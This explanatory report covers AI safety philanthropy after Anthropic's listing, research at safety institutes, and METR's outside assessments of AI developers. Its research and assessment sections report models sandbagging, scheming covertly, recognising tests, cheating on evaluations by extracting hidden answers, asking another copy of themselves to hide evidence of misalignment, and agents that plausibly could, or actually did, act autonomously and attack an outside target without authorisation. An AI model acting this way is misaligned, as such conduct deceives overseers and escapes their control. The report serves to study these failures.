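In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent a tenth of this each year, annual American giving would rise by about $37 billion. Berger used the same model when he spoke to Smith, rounding the figure to "$40-ish billion", or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. This giving would still be less than a tenth of the American total, and it covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare.

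Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Three sources of giving depend on its shares, and a fourth depends on OpenAI's. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives most of the Anthropic figures, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives the OpenAI figure. The Anthropic amounts below use the closing price on 23 November, $87.64 a share.

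| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (5% of the company) | $74 billion | No timetable for spending |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic employees, with the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| 80% of the shares of Anthropic's seven founders | $118 billion | Not legally binding; sales restricted for up to a year |
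| OpenAI Foundation (26% of OpenAI) | $130 billion | Depends on OpenAI's valuation |

Together these come to about $390 billion, close to Ransohoff's estimate. A tenth of that would be almost $40 billion a year, so the projection's arithmetic is reasonable. Its weak point is the assumption that donors will spend so fast. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Employees can also move shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

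The founders' promise is the least certain part. Anthropic's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value also changes quickly. In October, before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. At the listing price a few weeks later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. The shares then fell 21% in their first three days of trading, from an opening price of $111.50 to $87.64.

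It is unclear how much of this will reach safety institutes. Olson reports that Anthropic wants to keep much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. It has mentioned addressing AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. It has also ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political donations, which would exclude some of policy groups' work. The company's recent commitments include $200 million for research and other work on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the Bay Area.

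The employees are a better prospect. About half of them take part in the donation scheme, and the company adds three shares for every one that longer-serving staff pledge. Many of the founders and early staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where donations do the most good and has supported AI safety for years. But even Berger has "basically no idea" how much of their money will go through Coefficient, because each donor will decide individually.

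One per cent of the $40 billion would be enough to transform the field. It comes to $400 million a year, or roughly half a million dollars for each person at an independent institute in McAleese's count. The institutes are currently too small and too short of experienced supervisors to spend that much well. Kumar Garg, who runs the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The surplus might go into computing power, which a few large organisations could use much more easily than dozens of small ones.

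### Who holds Anthropic shares now

Some of the field's funders already have a financial connection to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor. According to Pollard, a spokesperson for Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, told *The New York Times* that the couple moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. They have not disclosed which non-profit.

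A non-profit connected to the field's main funders received Anthropic shares, but neither the size of the holding nor its present owner is public. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which collects tax filings from 2013 to 2024, lists the foundation's assets as $7.94 billion in 2024, but the couple moved the shares a year later, so that filing could not show the transfer. The foundation's expenses for 2024, $377 million, were also well below the roughly $650 million that Open Philanthropy must have directed that year if its giving then grew by about half to reach $1 billion. Even allowing for other donors, some of the couple's giving probably goes through other organisations.

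Tallinn is also connected to Anthropic, having led its first large investment round in 2021. An institute funded by both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has two donors, but both have had a stake in Anthropic.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also supported work on AI risk, invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares for $884 million to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). The sale gave more traditional foundations a chance to invest. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes how the head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, called the president of the Ford Foundation and then nearly a dozen others about buying some of the almost 30 million shares. They hoped that investors who cared about the social effects of AI could influence the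 company from within, a different approach from paying outsiders to examine it.

Groups that expect gifts from Anthropic staff still remember FTX, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The value of Bankman-Fried's promises depended entirely on the company behind them. Anthropic's shares are easier to value because anyone can trade them, but a recipient that hires staff in expectation of a donation would face much the same problem if the share price collapsed.

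### Whether the funders are too close to the industry

One problem with depending on AI shares is that funding becomes unstable. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a "derivative" of the valuations of the companies being scrutinised, meaning that its budget rises and falls with them. A crash could reduce grants just as developers were cutting their own safety teams.

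The connection has some advantage, though, because AI shares should be worth most when AI systems are advancing quickly and earning a great deal, which is also when safety research is most urgent. A foundation that owned only unrelated assets would be no richer then. But share prices rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI progress too, as Anthropic's first days on the market showed.

Bias is the more serious problem. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Williams published the argument on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The criticism is of effective altruism as a whole, but it matters here because the movement's donors pay for so many institutes.

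Funders and AI companies have personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. The OpenAI Foundation hired Coefficient's Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on preventing and treating disease.

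Such ties could lead a funder to avoid a project that might embarrass Anthropic, or to be harsher on OpenAI. An institute might favour regulation that its donors' company could easily comply with, or reject a proposal to halt AI development because a halt would wipe out much of the expected giving. Nobody would have to give an order. A researcher who hopes for a grant, or for a job at Anthropic, could choose another topic, and there would be no record of the decision.

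Berger rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation" and says Coefficient does not have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient exchanges information with the OpenAI Foundation, which is interested in many of the same subjects. Its history supports Berger up to a point. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded AI safety before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have adopted the cause to raise the value of Anthropic shares. That does not show how it would behave now if a grantee wanted to campaign against Anthropic.

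Another reply is that the movement's members do not share the industry's interest in speed. Only 5% of the users surveyed on its main online forum wanted to accelerate AI. But those users are not the people who approve large grants, and someone can oppose faster AI development in general while believing that Anthropic is the safest company to lead it. That belief may well be correct, but one would also expect it from someone who has many friends at Anthropic and stands to receive a donation from there, so their sincerity is not enough evidence for it.

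The best reply to Williams is probably practical. Berger told Smith that governments had struggled to keep staff in their own AI safety institutes, and that one does not necessarily want companies "regulating themselves". If donors close to the industry withdrew, many independent institutes would shrink or close, and AI companies, including Anthropic, would face less criticism. This justifies taking the money for now, but not leaving the arrangement as it is.

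Coefficient's money had built Redwood into a group that could help OpenAI investigate a serious incident. However, Coefficient is popular with Anthropic's executives, and OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. An equally thorough and unwelcome investigation of Anthropic by a Coefficient grantee would be stronger evidence of independence.

Other critics think effective altruism is too hostile to the industry. The Trump White House has attacked it sharply, and some people in the industry see Coefficient as a source of exaggerated fears. Critics disagree about the direction of the bias, but this does not prove that there is none.

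### Ways to reduce the dependence

Having more donors is the most obvious remedy. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare non-profit, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder and that medium-sized donors could play an outsize role. Coefficient is moving in this direction. In 2025, more than $200 million came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and Tuna now calls it "an explicitly multidonor organization", according to Stanford PACS.

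Those donors do not yet give much to AI safety. By the time Coefficient began offering free advice to anyone with large sums to give away, it had guided more than $300 million from outside donors over two years, mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If new donors all follow Coefficient's advice, an institute that Coefficient has turned down is no better off. Having more donors helps most when they decide independently, as the Audacious Project did when it chose to support METR.

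An institute can also refuse money from AI companies and their employees, as METR does. This removes the most direct form of pressure, but the institute gives up more money each year as those employees become some of the richest potential donors in the field. The policy is also hard to define, because a foundation may hold Anthropic shares and a donor-advised fund can pass on an employee's gift without naming the employee. A thorough policy would have to cover the source of a foundation's own wealth, and few institutes could afford to turn down Coefficient on those grounds.

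An institute with an endowment, a sum invested to provide permanent income, could keep operating even if it lost every funder. But endowments are expensive. If Redwood had invested its whole $36 million and spent 5% a year, it would have had $1.8 million annually, enough for only a handful of senior researchers in California. Many donors also prefer to spend quickly because they expect the decisive years for AI to come soon. The new wealth has made endowments more realistic, and a single large gift of shares, sold at once, would end the recipient's dependence on both the donor and the share price. Money in the bank does not, however, protect an institute from the university that employs its staff, as the case of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shows.

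Public money does not depend on Anthropic's share price, but it comes with political risks. Canada supports LawZero partly to strengthen its own AI industry. Britain's AI Security Institute funds independent institutes, but in the first half of 2026 the private charity Founders Pledge thought political support for it had weakened so much that a government could quickly dismantle years of work. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London policy institute, for opinion polls and press work to defend Britain's position on AI safety.

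## What the institutes research

Much of the institutes' technical research is meant to improve or test today's methods of training and monitoring AI. Some institutes, however, are preparing for those methods to fail on much more capable systems. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and has returned to run it, puts the chance of such a failure before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30% (*Returning to ARC*, 2026).

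The worry arises partly because training penalises only the bad behaviour that developers notice. A model may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well, and an ordinary test would not reveal the difference.

### Tests for scheming

An AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Apollo Research tests for this by putting a model in a situation where deception would serve some aim, then recording what it does. In one test, the model finds a document implying that its developers will not deploy it if it does too well in chemistry. The researchers then check whether it gets answers wrong on purpose.

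In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI studied whether training could remove such behaviour. They used 26 tests of "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. They trained the models with deliberative alignment, which Apollo Research describes as teaching a model to cite and apply a written specification of how it should behave. The training dealt with only one type of covert action, but the others became rarer too. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in the company's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

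The main objection is that the models may have noticed the tests. After training, o4-mini wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 5.5% of cases, up from 0.9%, and o3 did so in 4.5%, up from 2.3%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers also found that believing they were being tested caused models to scheme less. The written mentions look too rare to explain the whole improvement, especially in o3. But a model can notice a test without writing it down, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would persist in ordinary use.

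A talk about the project, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), discusses the related difficulty that scheming is deceptive by nature. Trainers who penalise every deception they catch may end up with a model that is better at hiding it.

In response to the objection about test awareness, Apollo said that the models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly. It also found no sign that they pursued long-term aims of their own, and it treated their covert actions as early signs of tendencies that stronger models might have. The first point is now weaker. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model reason at length about the test environment. OpenAI had also recorded incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

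METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade the monitors. Good test results are therefore hard to interpret, which is one reason OpenAI urges developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Other groups study how to use monitoring and limited permissions to restrain a possibly misaligned system, so that it can do little harm even if its training has failed.

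### Looking inside the models

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a language model do. There are billions of them, and nobody chose them individually, so the computation behind an answer is hard to follow. Researchers who could follow it would depend less on how a model behaves in tests.

The non-profit Transluce builds AI tools that describe in words what a model's neurons, its small computing units, respond to. In 2024 it used such a tool to find out why Meta's Llama 3.1 model answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Some of the active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks and others with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When the researchers switched off the neurons for Bible verses, the model tended to give the right answer.

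Timaeus studies how such structures form during training. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about models in which many different settings of the parameters, the model's internal numbers, produce the same behaviour. Its researchers use the theory to measure how complex a model's current solution is, and they track this complexity during training. They used the measure to divide the training of a small language model, with about three million parameters, into five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and later a mechanism for continuing patterns from earlier in the text.

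These results concern one mistake and one small model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* objects more broadly that almost all interpretability research aims at a partial understanding that people can grasp, while neural networks probably contain structures too complex for anyone to grasp fully. The part that nobody understands could contain a dangerous mechanism. However, even a partial explanation can expose a particular fault. Christiano accepts that evidence of misalignment could motivate repairs or support regulation, but worries that developers who find the fault may have no good way to remove it.

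### ARC's mathematics of neural networks

MIRI's work on agent foundations dealt with idealised reasoners, whereas ARC applies mathematics to actual neural networks. ARC wants explanations of networks that an algorithm can use, so an explanation may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people.

ARC begins with a simple safety scheme. Let M be an AI model that turns an input x into an output M(x), and let C be a "catastrophe detector" that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of C(M(x)) over all the inputs the model might receive is the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could train the model to reduce it. They could estimate this probability by running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, but if only one input in 10^18 causes one, finding it would take about 10^18 runs.

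Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In ARC's example, the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one in a million inputs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them to get 10^-18 takes about three million samples, a million for each condition, instead of about 10^18.

Real networks are much less tidy, but ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for all of them. Its "matching sampling principle" holds that every network has a reasonably short explanation with which a suitable algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can in the same time. The expected squared error of random sampling is the variance of the outputs divided by the number of samples. The first version of the principle allowed the explanation to simply state the answer,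 so ARC revised it to require the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that the algorithm deduces it from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation so far implies an average output of 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An opinion pollster would extrapolate from this sample and estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic algorithm without a structural explanation for the 1s still estimates 0 for the untested inputs, so its estimate of the average is 100/2^n. It may estimate an average of 1 only once it has an explanation for that average.

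ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* shows that the approach works for one simple kind of network, multilayer perceptrons whose weights are random, as they are before training. These networks repeatedly multiply a list of n numbers by a table of weights and replace any negative results with zero. For a fixed number of layers and a target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width n. The algorithm starts from an approximate probability distribution for the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that distribution, without running the network.

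ARC's best algorithms beat sampling across a very wide range of compute levels on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events, which matter most for safety. Taking N samples reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N. With similar amounts of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than one in N. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not tried to optimise it for the hardware.

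ARC's method is for untrained networks, which nobody deploys. It starts from bell-shaped distributions and tracks the simplest deviations from them, but training can make much more complicated deviations important. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which deviations to track and to update this advice at every step of training. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the updating method, which it expects to be much harder, as the inductive step.

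Nobody knows whether a search can find good explanations for trained networks. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique on a forum for AI researchers, offers an intuition for why it might. A network lacks the room to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so one could have had similar doubts about training. Yet training somehow finds where such facts can be compressed into a general rule, and a search for explanations might do the same.

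Christiano divides the uncertainty into two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every comparable surprise. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. Christiano puts the overall chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and expects a few years of its work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These numbers are personal judgements in a post that also advertises jobs at ARC. Christiano expects that if the approach fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually soon for research this theoretical.

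### Systems that are safe by design

As an alternative to explaining networks after training, LawZero is working on a different kind of AI system, which Bengio calls a Scientist AI. It would only try to understand the world and answer questions about it, whereas companies mostly want agents, which pursue goals by acting. The design that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 combines a world model that generates theories to explain the available data with an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities, so that the system would not become confident in one theory when several fit the evidence.

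The chief objection to a system without goals is that most customers would want AI to carry out tasks. Someone could also ask the system which action would best achieve a goal and then take that action, which would bring back much of the danger. In response, LawZero proposes using the system as a guardrail. Before an ordinary AI agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

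The guardrail would have to estimate very small probabilities accurately. If it allowed actions with up to a one in 10,000 chance of harm, and agents took a million actions a day, as many as 100 harmful actions could get through daily even if every estimate were correct. ARC is trying to solve much the same problem of rare events with a completely different method. LawZero's proposal also assumes that a system trained to predict the world will not acquire goals of its own, which researchers can test properly only on a working system.

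The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has an even broader aim. Its founders, Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, announced it in August 2026. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Vaikuntanathan is a cryptographer, and Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute.

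RESI models its approach on cryptography. People once made codes by trial and error, and others kept breaking them. The modern field began when researchers defined exactly what "secure" should mean and invented methods that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI wants similar definitions for AI safety, and mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before they deploy a system. Testing can find failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them. RESI also wants to know whether the guarantees still hold when safe components become part of a larger system with other models, tools and people.

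RESI has no technical result comparable to ARC's yet. When it introduced itself, it had not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups. Possible topics include incentives, cryptographic mechanisms, law and ways to check work that people delegate to an AI. RESI also has a harder starting point than cryptography did. Cryptographers can define a code's security by what an attacker with limited computing power can work out, but there is no obvious equivalent for "harm". RESI responds that definitions and methods develop together, and that proving one definition impossible to satisfy can help researchers find a better one.

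Another doubt is whether a new theoretical field can mature in time. RESI replies that fields can move quickly once the right people agree on the right questions, that it will use frontier AI throughout its research, and that partial results could already inform current systems. The time available depends on how fast AI capabilities grow, which METR tries to measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

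Scores on different AI tests are hard to compare because the tests vary in difficulty. METR therefore converts performance into a unit that people understand, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

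METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

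An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR gives it tools and limits its time and how much text it may process. Programs and human reviewers look for cheating before METR calculates the result. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Each task now has a human time t and a record of how often the agent succeeded. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the agent's success against the logarithm of t. One can write the predicted chance of success as

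P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half. On a graph, one draws a horizontal line at 50%, finds where it meets the curve, and reads off the task length below that point.

For example, if a model has a time horizon of one hour and a slope b of 1, the formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, equal ratios between task lengths are equal steps on the curve, so going from 15 minutes to one hour is the same step as going from one hour to four.

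The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate on tasks at its horizon is 50% on average, but it varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

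In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would be followed by one with a horizon of about 3.3 hours after a year and nearly 11 hours after two years.

Recent progress has been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth each year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts annual growth higher, at about tenfold. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

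### How reliable the time horizon is

METR's tests have become too easy for the best models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, it is hard to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and a few long tasks can change the estimate greatly. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

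*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates both the speed and the uncertainty. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the exact figure literally.

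By June, cheating had become a bigger problem than the shortage of long tasks. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

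| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | — |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

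METR revised its tests in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evidence on the abilities that matter for automating AI research, and warned in the full title that these are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

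Models did worse where success required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, since people have to judge the results.

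The most common complaint about the graph also rests on this gap between checkable tasks and the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people who share it often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR disputes that implication because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people timed on them know as little about the background as a new employee would. AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

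Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's graph were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong argument against using the graph to predict when AI will do whole jobs, but a weaker one against METR's measurements. Naam compared the companies' data with other people's extrapolations, which used a separate index of AI capability to extend the graph.

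Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, makes a narrower, statistical criticism, questioning the assumption that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons in earlier years may owe more to this easy range, which today's models have long since passed, than to better models.

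*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the times humans took to complete tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the horizons of the best models too low.

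The growth rate is thus better established than any single horizon, at least for software tasks with clear answers. It is also more useful to a researcher at ARC or RESI who wants to know how many years remain, but nobody has shown that it holds for tasks that require judgement.

### What institutes and company teams can each do

An institute can apply the same measurement to competing companies' models. METR has done this for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers, so people can plot the results as a single trend.

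Institutes can also take on research that will probably fail. A one-in-ten chance of explaining neural networks may be very valuable to the world, but it is hard to justify at a company that has to release another model in a few months. Companies have theorists who could do such work, but Kalai's move from OpenAI to RESI shows that some of them would rather do it elsewhere. However, developers may not use a theory developed outside their companies. RESI hopes they will adopt its designs because stronger assurances make models easier to release, and it plans to invite company researchers as visitors.

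Teams at AI companies can change their own models. Apollo could design tests for scheming, but it needed OpenAI to retrain o3 and o4-mini and see whether the scheming stopped. The companies also have the computing power to repeat experiments on commercial-size models, and they can add safeguards that work to their products.

Developers also know more about their models than outside evaluators do. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's unedited reasoning and a version without some of the usual safeguards, but OpenAI could have legally blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it in November. An outside team with only a few weeks' access to a finished model cannot tell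 whether training has made the model safer or only better at evading monitors. METR thinks that checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

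## How institutes examine AI companies from outside

In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines a model or a developer. METR has carried out several kinds, which are listed in its *Updates*. It has tested models shortly before their release, reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks, and investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. In 2026 it also sent people to attack the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, and another spent three weeks at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

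METR did all of this by invitation. It had no legal right to see documents or question employees, so each assessment depended on what the company agreed to.

### The stages of an assessment

The evaluators and the company first agree on which questions the evaluators may study, what they will see and who controls the final text. For METR's pilot with four developers, the law firm Neal & Leroy helped negotiate terms covering access to models, non-public information, a private report for each company and a public report on the industry. An agreement can leave out the most important question, and the company may narrow the scope later. During METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving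 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Evaluators also need access to models, records and staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its draft, so METR could see what the public version left out. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. But the company knows which records exist and the evaluators do not, so they may never ask for a document that would have changed their conclusions.

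Access is risky for the companies too, because an evaluator that knows several rivals' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near misses. A worse breach would give every developer a reason to share less with evaluators.

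Testing provides evidence that does not rest on the company's own account. Evaluators still have to check that the results are not misleading, since a model might do badly on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to look for signs of this in the model's reasoning. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating. It also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The test therefore still relied partly on OpenAI's word.

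Companies can usually redact passages they consider confidential before a report is published. This may do little harm. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the public GPT-5 evaluation left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report, but none of this affected METR's conclusions. In later agreements, METR kept the right to disclose that a company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Such disclosures still don't tell readers what was removed. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect.

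Publishing findings does not guarantee that a company will act on them. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the monitoring weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

### The pilot with four developers

In late 2025, METR (2025) planned a new kind of assessment, of each developer as a whole instead of a single model. METR would then combine the results into regular reports on whether the industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Tests before release miss part of this risk because a developer's staff may already be using the model. An AI agent that writes code inside the company and has access to its servers could do damage before the agent is released to customers.

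For the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used those models. METR studied what the models could do, how well aligned they were and how closely the companies monitored them. The resulting Frontier Risk Report has more than 300 pages.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) explains as a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. The finding is about what agents could have done, and a minimal deployment would fall well short of a permanent loss of control, since people could presumably shut it down once they noticed it. But METR's conclusion looked much less speculative after a large group of agents at OpenAI spent several days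 in July on an attack that nobody had authorised.

The pilot covered only developers that volunteered. xAI and the Chinese developers were not in it, and a company with poor safeguards has the least reason to join. This supports the call in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* for Congress to make such assessments mandatory. Each company received its own private report, but the public account covered the four together, which made it harder for outsiders to tell which was doing worst.

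### The investigation at OpenAI

After the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them under a METR contract. They spent six days at OpenAI.

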